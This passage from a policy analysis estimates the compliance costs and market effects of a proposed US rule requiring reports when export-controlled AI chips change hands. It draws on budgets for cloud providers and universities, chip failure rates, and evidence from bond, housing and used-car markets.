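If a lender seizes a server, it may be unclear who should file the report. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, repossessing the server doesn't make the lender its owner. Ownership usually passes when the lender sells the server, or when the borrower agrees to let the lender keep it in place of the debt. The borrower therefore still owns the server just before the sale, but it may be bankrupt and have no staff left to file. If the lender instead takes over the cluster and rents it out, as McNulty says xAI's lenders may do, there may be no sale to report.

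Whether an acquisition or merger counts as a chip transfer depends on its legal structure. If a buyer acquires the provider's shares, the same company still owns the chips, but buying the chips directly is a sale. A merger that folds one company into another falls between these cases, and without a report, BIS's records would list the chips under a company that no longer exists.

In a warranty replacement, the provider returns the failed chip to the manufacturer or server maker and receives one with a different serial number. Nobody pays for either chip, so it isn't clear whether the exchange counts as a sale. But if the rule ignored these exchanges, BIS's records would still list the failed chip instead of its replacement.

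The table compares the reference duty with Grunewald and Fist's 2025 draft, which applies only to foreign transfers above its threshold.

| Event | Reference duty | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Seller reports, provider confirms | Previous owner reports |
| Lease and return | No report | Only if the chips move to another address |
| Sale and leaseback | Report | Report |
| Seizure by a lender | Probably when the lender sells or keeps the chips | Probably when the chips move or change owner |
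| Merger | Depends on the deal | May need a report |
| Move between a firm's own sites | No report | Report |
| Warranty replacement | Unclear | Probably a report |

Providers outside the United States also have to follow the export rules on in-country transfers, which can apply even if the owner stays the same. Morrison Foerster describes a January 2026 case in which a European company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking equipment to a restricted factory within China. A provider in Malaysia that leases out whole servers would therefore have to check its customer even when no transfer report was due.

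### How often data-centre chips fail

The number of warranty reports depends on how many chips fail badly enough to need replacing. Most published figures measure something broader, such as how often a fault interrupts a training run, and many of those faults disappear after a restart.

CNAS estimates that 5 percent of A100s fail each year. The A100's specification implies a rate of only 0.92 percent, but CNAS multiplies it by about five because the chips in Titan, a supercomputer, ran for about three years between failures instead of the specified 16. That is a large adjustment to base on one machine with much older chips.

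McNulty's figure is higher, at roughly 9 percent a year. It is extrapolated from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, in which 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures among 16,384 H100s interrupted the work.

A later run at Meta seems to have gone better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight chips, that is roughly 10 interruptions a year per 100 chips. About a third came from the chips or their memory, an annual rate of around 3 percent. The true rate is somewhat higher, because some of the faults Meta counted under server connections also involved the chips.

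Far fewer chips need replacing than these rates suggest. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. The chips had 13 hardware failures, an annual rate of 17 percent, but most error types needed only a reset or a reboot. The paper documents one replacement, of a chip that its server had stopped detecting.

The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 22.7 percent across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. It also cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as 40 GB A100s, so newer chips may need replacing more often.

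Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined 848 A40s and A100s at the University of Illinois over about two and a half years. Only six had memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct by itself, mostly during testing. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, ran 128 second-hand V100s, an older model, for a year. One chip failed, and resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. They had stress-tested the chips first and removed the weak ones, which a provider in a hurry might not do.

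| Source | Chips | What the figure counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A100 | Manufacturer's specification | 0.9% |
| CNAS | A100 | Specification adjusted for heavy use | 5% |
| McNulty | H100 | Interruptions from the chip or its memory | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Model not given | Interruptions from the chip or its memory | About 3% |
| Lablup | B200 | Hardware failures | 17% |
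| Lablup | B200 | Documented replacements (one chip) | 1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Used V100 | Failed chips (one chip) | 0.8% |

A replacement rate of 1 to 5 percent a year seems most likely, though the low end is based on two individual chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026), another paper on recovery, cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. That figure appears to cover all the hardware in IBM's clusters, including parts that a transfer report would leave out.

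### A small cloud provider's budget

Suppose a provider owns 2,000 chips. In one year it replaces 100 of them (5 percent) under warranty and sells 500 older ones to a single buyer. The budget uses the standard assumptions of two hours per report, three minutes per chip and $80 an hour, and assumes each replacement needs its own report.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One sale of 500 chips | 27 | $2,160 |
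| 100 warranty replacements | 205 | $16,400 |
| Fixed cost | | $20,000 |
| Total | 232 | $38,560 |

The total works out to $77 for each chip sold. Exempting warranty replacements would cut the total to $22,160, or $44 a chip. The replacements cost far more to report than the sale because they require 100 reports instead of one, even though they cover only a fifth as many chips.

At a 1 percent failure rate, the provider would have to report 20 replacements, at a cost of about $3,300. At McNulty's 9 percent rate, reporting 180 replacements would cost about $29,500. The provider might also have to confirm that it had received each new chip. Confirming 100 chips at 34 minutes each would add $4,500.

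Monthly reports would save almost as much as an exemption. If BIS accepted one report a month for all the chips sent back to the same manufacturer, reporting the 100 replacements would take 29 hours and cost about $2,300. BIS would still get every serial number. A full exemption would save the provider the remaining $2,300, but about 5 percent of its serial numbers in BIS's records would become wrong each year.

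CNAS counted on frequent replacements to keep its inspections from disrupting data centres, but the same replacements would make reporting more expensive.

An exemption could also reduce the fixed cost. A provider that reports replacements about twice a week might want software and a trained employee, but one that reports a single sale every few years could probably use a spreadsheet and pay for a few hours of advice. If that lowered its fixed cost to $2,000, reporting would cost $4,160 in total, or about $8 a chip.

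The estimate of 27 hours for the sale is probably too high, since most of that time is spent reading serial numbers. If the servers were still running and a script collected the numbers in almost no time, the report would cost about $160.

Compliance costs matter more for cheaper chips. In March 2026, Cao and colleagues put second-hand prices without servers at $18,500 for an H100 and $5,800 for an 80 GB A100. The full budget of $38,560 would be 0.4 percent of the price of 500 H100s and 1.3 percent of the price of 500 A100s. eBay listings suggested a price of only $1,900 for a 40 GB A100, so the budget would be 4 percent of the price of 500 of those.

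Providers that buy second-hand chips may get little from a warranty exemption. Cao and colleagues say warranties tend to last about three years, roughly as long as large data centres keep their chips. A later owner would probably have to scrap a failed chip and buy another, and the reference duty clearly requires a report for each. To help these providers, an exemption would have to cover failed chips whether or not they are under warranty.

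Some of the fixed cost may cover work that providers should be doing anyway. Morrison Foerster advises them to log who uses their machines and from where, and to write audit rights into their contracts. A provider that does this already has someone who understands export controls. That person would still have to learn the new form, but would already know what a controlled chip is.

### What universities already record

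Universities that buy equipment with US federal grants must already keep an inventory of it. Under the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, the record for each item must include a description, a serial number "or another identification number", the source of funding, the owner, the cost, the location and the condition. When the university disposes of the item, it must add the date and the sale price. Staff must check the equipment against the records at least once every two years and investigate any loss, damage or theft.

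These records contain much of a transfer report, but not all of it.

| Transfer report | Grant equipment record |
|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | Possibly only the server's number or an asset tag |
| Model | Usually in the description |
| Seller | Yes, as the owner |
| Buyer | Not on the list |
| Delivery site | No, only the university's own location |
| Date of sale | Yes |

The inventory also leaves out cheaper purchases. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service defines equipment as an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or less if the university's own accounts use a lower threshold. Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance* notes that the federal threshold used to be $5,000. A complete H100 server costs far more than either amount, but a laboratory that buys one used A100 for $5,800 may not have to record it.

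Universities also have lighter duties for some expensive equipment. Under the eCFR, the Defense Department may give a university ownership of equipment bought with a research grant "without further obligation to the Federal Government". According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Government Funded Property Policy*, the grant notice generally states when this applies. A university may still list such equipment for its own accounts or insurance.

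Where the rules apply, the records depend on researchers reporting changes to the administration. The University of Colorado Boulder makes the lead researcher and the department's property manager responsible for reporting changes in a machine's use, condition or location. The University of Minnesota records when someone last reported an item's location and condition. It also takes inventory every two years and follows up any differences it finds. That interval is much longer than the 30 days the reference duty allows for reporting a sale or loss.

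These rules may change. In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of the federal grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress has blocked the budget office from finishing the rewrite through 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

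### How chips leave a university

Universities can already take months to sell equipment bought with grants. Witt O'Brien's, a consultancy, says a university may first have to ask the funding agency what to do with the equipment, and can go ahead if it hears nothing for 120 days. If a $25,000 chip lost 2 percent of its value a month, it would lose about $2,000 during that wait, or about 18 times the $109 per chip that the university in the example would spend on the transfer report. The consultancy also says universities must keep the records for at least three years after disposal, compared with five under the reference duty.

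Many universities sell old equipment through a surplus property office, often by public auction. The office may not know who the buyer is until the auction ends, and a buyer who collects the servers in person may not say where they are going. To file a transfer report, the office would have to ask for the destination. It could require bidders to give a delivery address, which would cost very little.

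A trade-in is also a sale, with credit towards a new machine instead of cash. SRAI (2025), an association of research administrators, says the grant rules let a university trade in or sell old equipment and put the proceeds towards its replacement. The university would have to report the trade-in, and the dealer would confirm it.

Universities donate old servers to colleges and schools, and researchers who change jobs sometimes take equipment to their new institution. The reference duty mentions only sales, so it doesn't clearly cover either case, while Grunewald and Fist's draft counts gifts as changes of ownership. If BIS left gifts out, a college could later sell a server that BIS had no record of it owning.

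Chips that a single laboratory bought are the hardest to track. The university normally owns them, but only a few people in one department may know they exist. A student might move a card to another computer or throw it away, and only throwing it away requires a report. To find such chips, the university could write to every laboratory that might have one. If 200 laboratories each spent 15 minutes replying, that would take 50 hours and cost $4,000, more than the budget for selling 32 chips.

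### A university's budget

A report on one lot of 32 chips takes two hours, plus 1.6 hours for the serial numbers. At $80 an hour, that is $288, or $9 a chip. The budget adds 40 hours for learning the rule, which is 92 percent of the new total of 43.6 hours. That total comes to $3,488, or $109 a chip.

The 40 hours are an assumption. They would cover finding out that the duty exists, checking which models it applies to, setting up an account with BIS, and deciding whether the laboratory, the surplus office or the lawyers should file. BIS's estimate of 25 hours for a one-time report on foreign technology is the nearest official figure.

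| Sale | Filing | Learning | Total | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips in one lot | 3.6 hours | 40 hours | $3,488 | $109 |
| 32 chips in one lot, faster learning | 3.6 hours | 25 hours | $2,288 | $72 |
| 32 chips as four separate servers | 9.6 hours | 40 hours | $3,968 | $124 |
| One eight-chip server | 2.4 hours | 40 hours | $3,392 | $424 |

If the university sold 32 A100s at $5,800 each, the $3,488 would be about 2 percent of the proceeds. For a single server with eight 40 GB A100s at $1,900 each, the cost would be 22 percent of the chips' value. A university that sold another server five years later might have to pay much of the learning cost again, because the rule or the staff would probably have changed.

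Many research universities have an export control office, which could reduce the time needed to learn the rules. Its staff may already know that the controls cover the H100. But these offices mainly deal with foreign shipments, foreign partners and visiting researchers, so the surplus office, which sells the university's used equipment, may never have asked them about a domestic sale.

The university could also ask an asset disposition firm that already knows the rule to prepare the report, but as the seller, the university would remain legally responsible for it.

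### Objections from the two groups

Small cloud providers and universities do not appear to have commented publicly on the cost of a transfer report. They have had little opportunity, because no agency has formally proposed requiring one. The open comment period on BIS's November rule is their first chance to raise related costs, and Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would give them another.

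Universities could reasonably object that $3,500 is a lot to spend on reporting 32 old chips to BIS. But smugglers do buy in small quantities. Morrison Foerster describes alleged smugglers at ALX Solutions, a California company, who received about $1 million from one company in China, enough for 40 chips at $25,000 each, along with other payments. ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, and a surplus office that sells to the highest bidder would have had no particular reason to notice its age.

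## Would reporting reduce trading or lower resale values?

The reference duty would cost about $30 a chip, which is probably too little to noticeably change the price of H100s or the number sold. It could stop some sales of old chips in small lots, where the cost can exceed a fifth of the price. The reference duty gives buyers no way to check the record of a chip's past owners. If they could check it, the record might reassure them and raise resale values.

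Nobody has measured these effects for AI chips. The best evidence comes from the markets for corporate bonds, houses and used cars, which all differ from the chip market in important ways.

### How a reporting cost could stop sales

A sale makes sense when the chip is worth more to the buyer than to the seller and the difference covers the cost of the deal. If a university would accept as little as $1,880 for an old A100 and a broker would pay up to $1,900, they can agree on a price in between. But if reporting costs them $30 in total, more than the $20 difference, the university keeps the chip, as it would if the sale were taxed $30.

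The university could avoid the cost by keeping the chip in storage, and some of these chips would probably end up there. Scrapping the chip wouldn't avoid the cost, because the reference duty also covers destruction.

For the broker that sells 1,000 chips a year, about $10 of the $30 cost per chip is staff time added by each sale, and the other $20 is a share of the fixed cost. Only the $10 should affect whether the broker makes one more sale, but the fixed cost affects whether it deals in controlled chips at all.

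A broker that earns 5 percent on each sale before reporting costs has to sell about 122 A100s a year at $3,500 each to cover $20,000 in fixed reporting costs plus staff time. For H100s at $25,000 each, it has to sell 17. A broker that sells fewer might stop trading AI chips and trade ordinary servers instead. If the fixed cost were $2,000, the A100 broker would need to sell only 13 chips.

When brokers leave, sellers get fewer bids. A standard result from auction theory gives a rough idea of the damage. If bidders' valuations of an A100 are spread evenly between $3,000 and $4,000, and the winner pays what the second-highest bidder would have paid, the expected price is:

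price = $3,000 + $1,000 × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of bidders. Going from five bidders to four lowers the price from $3,667 to $3,600. That $67 loss is more than twice the broker's reporting cost. Going from 20 bidders to 19 lowers the price by only $5. A seller of 500 H100s can probably attract many bidders, while a university selling one old server may attract only two or three. Those few may be the small brokers with the most reason to leave.

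### Who would bear the cost

The seller files the report under the reference duty, but it may not bear the whole cost, because it can try to charge more. How much it can pass on depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price:

seller's share = buyers' response / (buyers' response + sellers' response)

How buyers and sellers split the cost of reporting depends on how much each responds to price. If a 1 percent price change alters the number of chips buyers want by 1 percent and the number sellers offer by 0.5 percent, sellers bear two-thirds of the cost. On a $30 cost, buyers would pay $10 more and sellers would keep $20 less.

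An owner whose chips are already in a warehouse would bear most of the reporting cost because it has little choice but to sell, while one whose chips are still earning rent can wait for a better offer. Scarcity can also shift the cost to sellers. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, argues that home sellers bear more of a sales tax when few homes are on the market. They can already charge the most a buyer will pay, and the tax reduces that amount. By this reasoning, sellers of H100s would have borne most of a reporting cost in 2026.

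Small dealers would also be unable to pass most of their reporting costs on to buyers, because they compete with firms whose costs are far lower. A broker selling 100 chips a year might spend $210 a chip on reporting, but the market price would rise by $10 or $30 at most. The broker would have to absorb the rest or persuade its suppliers to accept less.

Lower resale values also reduce what buyers will pay for new chips. If a buyer expects to receive $30 less in four years and borrows at 12.5 percent a year, that loss is worth about $19 today, which hardly matters for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. But if many brokers left and resale prices fell by 5 percent, the loss on a $25,000 resale would be $1,250, or about $780 today. A lender that advances 70 percent of the expected resale value would also lend $875 less per chip. The 5 and 70 percent figures are assumptions.

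Resale conditions probably affect first buyers and lenders too. Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin (2022), in *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs*, found that after US bond trades became public, the extra interest that companies paid on new bonds, compared with a benchmark rate, fell by 0.14 percentage points. On a $5 billion loan, that would save $7 million a year.

Chip loans have more room for improvement. Before terms eased, CoreWeave's chip-backed loans carried rates roughly 8.5 percentage points above the benchmark, according to McNulty, who calls such premiums "the price of guessing". A reliable ownership record might reduce the guessing a little if lenders could see it, but they still wouldn't know what a chip will sell for.

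### How a record could raise prices instead

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can shrink when sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. His example was used cars, which Americans call "lemons" when they are bad. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) restates the argument and adds a regulator that helps buyers judge a car's quality.

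The same argument applies to chips. Suppose used H100s all look alike, but each is worth between $10,000 and $20,000 to its owner, depending on how worn it is. Every value in that range is equally common, and a buyer would value each chip 20 percent more than its owner does.

If all the chips were for sale, the average one would be worth $15,000 to its owner and $18,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell the chips apart would therefore offer $18,000. Owners of chips worth more than that to them would refuse, so the average quality of the remaining chips would fall and buyers would offer only $16,800. More owners would then drop out, until the price settled at $15,000 with the better half of the chips unsold, even though buyers would pay more for those chips if they could recognise them. In Akerlof's most extreme case, where the worst goods are worth nothing, the whole market can disappear.

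Estimates for cars suggest the problem can be expensive. In *Durables and Lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues used Danish records of car ownership, income and wealth to estimate how far sale prices fall below the average value of similar cars. In the first year of ownership the gap was 12 percent of the price, and it shrank quickly after that. On a $25,000 chip, 12 percent would be $3,000, or 100 times the broker's reporting cost.

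The gap is probably smaller for chips, because most buyers are professionals who can test them. Genesove's *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* studied car dealers who sell to one another. Some dealers send most of their trade-ins to wholesale auctions, while others keep the good ones for their own customers. If auction buyers worry about lemons, they should pay more for cars from the first group. Genesove found only weak evidence that they do.

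A transfer record could reassure a buyer who fears a chip is stolen by showing that the seller is the recorded owner and that nobody has reported the chip lost. It could also reveal a break in the chain of owners, a possible sign of smuggling. But the buyer would learn little about wear, because the reference duty doesn't collect operating hours or temperatures. They could only guess at wear from the chip's age and the kinds of firms that had owned it.

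None of this helps if the file is confidential. *Access to car history* (2025), from Ireland's consumer protection agency, the CCPC, found that Irish car buyers have a similar problem. The state already collects much of the information they need, such as mileage readings, but they either can't get it or have to pay a commercial provider. The agency wants the state to support a free online portal.

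Chip buyers wouldn't need to see everything that is reported. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) analyses how an official who wants more trade or higher prices should choose what to reveal about quality. It cites earlier work on bank stress tests in which full disclosure can do harm by making banks less willing to share risks. For chips, the comparable harm would be exposing brokers' suppliers and customers. Telling buyers only whether the seller is the recorded owner would avoid most of that.

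### What happened when bond trades became public

Until 2002, the US corporate bond market worked rather like the market for used AI chips. Professionals got quotes mostly by telephone, and nobody published the prices of completed trades (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008, *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*). From July 2002, dealers had to report every trade to their regulator through a system called TRACE, at first within 75 minutes.

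The regulator received all the reports from the start but published them in stages. It began with the largest and safest bonds and added others in March 2003, October 2004 and February 2005. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) used the staged release to compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose trades were still secret. It measured dealers' spreads directly, from cases where a dealer bought some bonds and resold the same quantity within a week.

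| | All bonds studied | Mostly high-yield bonds, published last |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying and reselling, per trade | −18.5% | −22.9% |
| Number of trades | −11.7% | −71.1% |
| Total volume traded | No significant change | No significant change |

High-yield bonds come from riskier companies and trade less often, which makes them the closer comparison for used chips. The bonds in the last group averaged less than one trade every three days, so a 71 percent drop means few lost trades. Most of the lost trades were under $100,000, although supporters of the rule had expected small investors to trade more.

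The figures for these bonds are not very consistent. The average trade size grew by only 4.3 percent, so a 71 percent drop in the number of trades should have reduced total volume sharply. Either the drop is overstated or the volume estimate is too imprecise to detect a fall. It seems safer to conclude that small trades in rarely traded bonds declined than to rely on the exact percentage.

Customers gained largely at the dealers' expense. Asquith and colleagues estimate that trading costs fell by about $605 million a year and dealers' revenue by about $695 million. Almost all dealers told researchers that trading had become harder.

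Other studies also found that spreads narrowed for the bonds that trade most. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, estimated that trading costs fell by about 50 percent for the first bonds whose prices were published, and by 20 percent for bonds whose prices were not yet public. They interpret the second decline as a spillover, because dealers could use the published prices to value similar bonds. But they compared costs before and after publication began, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

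The results are less favourable for bonds that are hard to resell. Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024), who work at Barclays, found that publishing trades in European bonds raised costs for large trades and for older bonds. Dealers also became more likely to match a buyer with a seller instead of buying the bonds themselves. Barclays deals in bonds and so has an interest in this result, but it is plausible, because a dealer that holds something for weeks takes more risk when everyone knows what it paid. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) reports that bond prices also became worse at predicting defaults, which suggests that some well-informed traders stayed away.

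The bond evidence applies only weakly to chips, because bond reporting makes prices public. A chip report under the reference duty would contain no price and would go only to BIS, so it would not narrow spreads or reduce dealer revenue as bond reporting did.

The staged design also can't show what reporting itself cost, because dealers had to report trades in every group of bonds from July 2002, whether or not those trades were made public. Opponents had warned that compliance would be expensive for small firms, but nobody has systematic data on trading before the rule began. We therefore don't know whether reporting alone reduced trading, which is the most important question for chips.

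### What a tax on home sales did

Taxes on home sales are better evidence of the effect of cost alone, because they give buyers no new information. In February 2008, Toronto, but not its surrounding suburbs, began charging home buyers a tax averaging 1.1 percent of the price, on top of an existing provincial tax. Dachis, Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The effects of land transfer taxes on real estate markets*, compared sales of single-family homes on either side of the city border, before and after the tax.

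The tax reduced home sales by about 15 percent. Most of the estimates lie between 10 and 20 percent, depending on how they adjust for trends and how close to the border the included homes are. Sales of homes under C$400,000 fell by 32 percent because of the tax. The estimated fall for more expensive homes was 9 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

House prices fell by roughly the amount of the tax. Although the law made buyers pay it, sellers bore most of the cost through lower prices. The estimate is rough because an effect of 1 percent is hard to detect when homes differ so much.

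Buyers also rushed to beat the deadline, and sales in Toronto were about 20 percent higher than expected in the last two months of 2007. A chip dealer would have little reason to rush a sale to save $30 a chip, but a university might do so if it could then avoid learning the reporting rule.

A later study, *To Own or to Rent?* (Han, Ngai and Sheedy, 2025), shows that such a tax affects some buyers more than others. It used records of sales and leases in the Toronto area and found that purchases by people who wanted to live in the home fell by 9.6 percent, while purchases by investors who wanted to rent it out rose by 9.3 percent. Both groups paid the tax, but people who live in the home they own expect to pay it again each time they move, whereas a landlord can keep the same house through many tenants.

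Chip reporting could have a similar effect, because renting out a chip requires no report. Firms that buy and sell chips often would be at a disadvantage to large cloud companies that keep them for years and rent them out, but at a cost of $30 a chip the disadvantage would be tiny.

If the Toronto result applied directly to chips, each reporting cost equal to 1 percent of a chip's price would reduce sales by about 14 percent. A $30 cost would then reduce sales of $25,000 H100s by about 2 percent, sales of $3,500 A100s by 12 percent, and sales of $1,000 chips by about 40 percent.

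These figures are probably too high, because a company gets nothing from keeping a retired server, whereas a family that decides not to move still has a house to live in. Counting only the broker's $10 of staff time would also lower the estimate for H100s to 0.6 percent. The 40 percent figure extrapolates well beyond the 1.1 percent tax that the researchers observed. The size of the effect is uncertain even for houses. Wu (2025) notes in *Effect of Land Transfer Taxes on Real Estate Markets* that studies of the Toronto tax have produced varying results.

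### What vehicle records did for used cars

The mileage record for American cars is the closest parallel to a chip record that buyers can check. Dishonest sellers used to turn back odometers to make cars look less worn. A 1986 federal law requires the seller to write the mileage on the car's title, the document that proves ownership, whenever the car changes hands. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, this creates a permanent paper trail. Auction companies must also keep records for at least four years.

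States began enforcing the law at different times, so researchers can compare them. *Information Reliability and Market Outcomes* reports that asking prices rose by 9.7 percent and that cars sold 13.4 percent faster, judging by how often sellers repeated their advertisements. Prices also became about a third more sensitive to mileage, which suggests buyers had started to trust the stated mileage. The study uses advertised prices, so it can't show what buyers paid.

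Ownership history also seems useful. *Can You Judge a Car by Its History?* follows dealers who began or stopped giving buyers free history reports for all their cars. The reports shortened the time to sell a car by 5.5 days, or 14 percent. Buyers were also less likely to resell the car within a year, which suggests they were happier with it, and they appeared to learn from the list of past owners as well as from accident records. The dealers chose their own policies, though, so some of the effect could come from other changes they made.

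A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes*, Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2010) had inspectors examine 8,096 cars that dealers were selling at a wholesale auction, and posted the inspection reports online only for cars whose serial numbers ended in an even digit.

For the first ten weeks, about 43 percent of the cars sold, with or without a posted report. Few buyers seemed to know the reports existed. The auction house then began emailing all its buyers every week. From then on, 45.5 percent of cars with a posted report sold, compared with 39.2 percent of those without. Average revenue per car offered, counting unsold cars as zero, was $626 (19 percent) higher for cars with reports. The gap fell to $439 when the researchers adjusted for differences between sellers, weeks and cars.

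Almost all of the gain came from selling more cars, not from higher prices. The final version of the paper, *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer 2015), explains that reports help dealers find the cars that suit their customers. Even a bad report can increase competition, because some dealers want cheap, battered cars. The same may be true of chips. A small cloud provider might want a worn A100 for light work, as long as it knows the chip's condition.

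The experiment tested reports on physical condition, which a transfer report doesn't include, so there is no reason to expect the same 19 percent gain for chip owners. In the first ten weeks, the condition reports were already online but had no effect until buyers knew where to look. Transfer reports would be even less useful to buyers, because BIS would keep them confidential.

Buyers who can see a record seem to value it. Kelley Blue Book's *Vehicle History Reports Explained* lists prices of $30 and $45 for one car's history from the two main providers. That is about what the broker would spend on reporting one chip, and most chips in this trade cost thousands of dollars. Some chip buyers might pay a similar fee to check a serial number, but nobody seems to have asked them.

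### How $30 compares with ordinary price differences

For an H100, $30 is very small compared with the price differences that buyers and sellers already accept. Refurbishing may add $4,500 to $7,500 to the price, which is the closest available proxy for a dealer's spread, and $30 is less than 1 percent of that. Stoa's illustrative gap between a private sale and a sale on its own exchange works out to about $2,400 a chip, or 80 times the $30.

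Prices also move by more than $30 within days. The March 2026 jump in Barkr's index of resale prices added about $1,900 to the price of a $25,000 chip, or $64 a day. At the index's average pace since July 2024, a chip gains $30 in about four days. A seller that waits a week for a better offer therefore risks more than the report costs.

Reporting takes up a larger share of the price of cheaper chips, because its cost doesn't fall with the price. The $30 cost is 0.12 percent of the price of a $25,000 chip and 3 percent of the price of a $1,000 one. For a reseller with a 5 percent profit margin, a 3 percent cost would take more than half the profit.

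### Which sellers are most exposed

Reporting costs would affect sellers most if their chips are old, their lots are small or they seldom sell. The table compares the costs per chip from the earlier budgets with typical chip prices.

| Seller | Chip and price | Reporting cost per chip | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition firm, 5,000 chips a year | H100, $25,000 | $10 | 0.04% |
| Broker, 1,000 chips a year | H100, $25,000 | $30 | 0.12% |
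| Broker, 1,000 chips a year | A100, $3,500 | $30 | 0.9% |
| University, one lot of 32 chips | 80 GB A100, $5,800 | $109 | 2% |
| Small cloud provider, 500 sold and 100 replaced | 40 GB A100, $1,900 | $77 | 4% |
| Broker, 100 chips a year | A100, $3,500 | $210 | 6% |
| University, one eight-chip server | 40 GB A100, $1,900 | $424 | 22% |

The university with one server is the most likely to decide not to sell. It would still have about $11,800 left after reporting costs, but someone on the staff would have to think that was worth the effort. It might also sell without reporting, perhaps because it didn't know it had to report.

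The small broker would probably stop trading A100s unless it could keep its fixed cost down. Its regular suppliers, many of them also small, would then have fewer firms to sell to.

The number of exposed sellers would probably grow over time. By MPAK's figures, the A100's price has fallen an average of 1.8 percent a month since launch. At that rate, a $1,900 chip would be worth $1,000 in about three years, or later if prices hold up as they did in 2026. Unless BIS raises its performance thresholds, owners would then have to report chips that are hardly worth selling.

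## Would reporting push sales into unreported channels?

Some owners would not report their sales, mostly because they had never heard of the requirement or thought one old server wasn't worth reporting. Smuggling would probably change little. In April 2026, a banned B300 chip sold for about $56,000 more in China than in the United States, so a $30 reporting cost wouldn't affect a smuggler's decision. Brokers that sell regularly would usually lose more by skipping reports than they would save.

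### Why a seller might not report

Some owners would fail to report sales out of ignorance, not to evade the rule. A laboratory selling a server at a surplus auction, for example, may not know that it has to report the sale. A larger fine wouldn't change the behavior of an owner who has never heard of the requirement, but a reminder from the auction house might lead them to report.

Other lawful sellers would know they had to report but skip it to save time. Their decision would depend on how long a report takes, how likely BIS is to notice a missing one, and whether buyers ask for a record.

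A third kind of seller supplies buyers who are not legally allowed to have the chips. A truthful report would incriminate this seller, so they would withhold or falsify it even if filing were free. Their decision to sell depends instead on the price offered and the risk of seizure and prosecution.

A low filing rate, such as the 30 percent for FinCEN's ownership reports shortly before the deadline, doesn't show which of these reasons caused it.

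### The lawful seller's choice

A lawful seller that cares only about money will file a report if:

filing cost < chance of detection × penalty + loss of buyers who insist on a record

No proposal sets a fine for a missed transfer report, so the numbers here are assumptions. If a report costs $30 a chip, BIS discovers 1 missed report in 100, and the fine is $1,000 a chip, then the expected fine is $10 a chip. A seller that didn't consider its buyers would save $20 a chip by not filing.

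Now suppose that some buyers refuse chips without a record, and that losing them lowers the seller's price by 1 percent. On a $25,000 H100, that is a loss of $250, far more than the $30 cost of filing. On a $3,500 A100, the loss is $35, which brings the total cost of not filing to $45, so filing is still cheaper. On a $1,900 A100, the loss is $19, and the seller would save $1 by not filing.

Buyers would have some reason to insist that sellers report. Under the reference duty, buyers must confirm the seller's report, and if the seller hasn't filed one, their own later report will list chips that BIS has no record of them buying. Nobody knows how many buyers would refuse an unreported sale, but in the earlier auction example, going from five bidders to four lowered the price of an A100 by $67.

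If no buyer insisted on a report, the fine would be the only incentive to file one. The table shows how large the fine per chip would have to be to make filing worthwhile.

| Seller | Saved per chip by not filing | Fine needed at 1% detection | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker that already has its software and training | $10 | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| Broker with 1,000 chips a year that avoids the fixed cost too | $30 | $3,000 | $600 | $120 |
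| Broker with 100 chips a year | $210 | $21,000 | $4,200 | $840 |
| University with one eight-chip server | $424 | $42,400 | $8,480 | $1,696 |

The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the same limits applied to transfer reports, the maximum fine for not reporting the transfer of an eight-chip server would be at least $37,500 per chip. BIS would be unlikely to fine a university that much for forgetting to file a report, so a realistic fine is far lower.

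The university's $424 compliance cost also overstates its incentive to avoid reporting. Most of that cost is time spent learning the rule, and a university deciding whether to file has already spent some of that time.

The chance of detecting an unreported sale would depend on when the seller bought the chip. If the seller bought it after the duty began, BIS would list the seller as the owner, and a report from any later owner would reveal the missing report. A chip bought before the duty began might not be in BIS's records, so its first sale could easily go unnoticed. Many university chips would be in that position, so universities, the owners least likely to know about the duty, would also be among the hardest to catch.

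### What happened when states extended gun checks

Some of the best evidence on small, occasional sellers comes from US gun laws. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check on each buyer but exempts private sellers. Some states also require checks for private sales, which adds a step to resales that are hard for the authorities to see.

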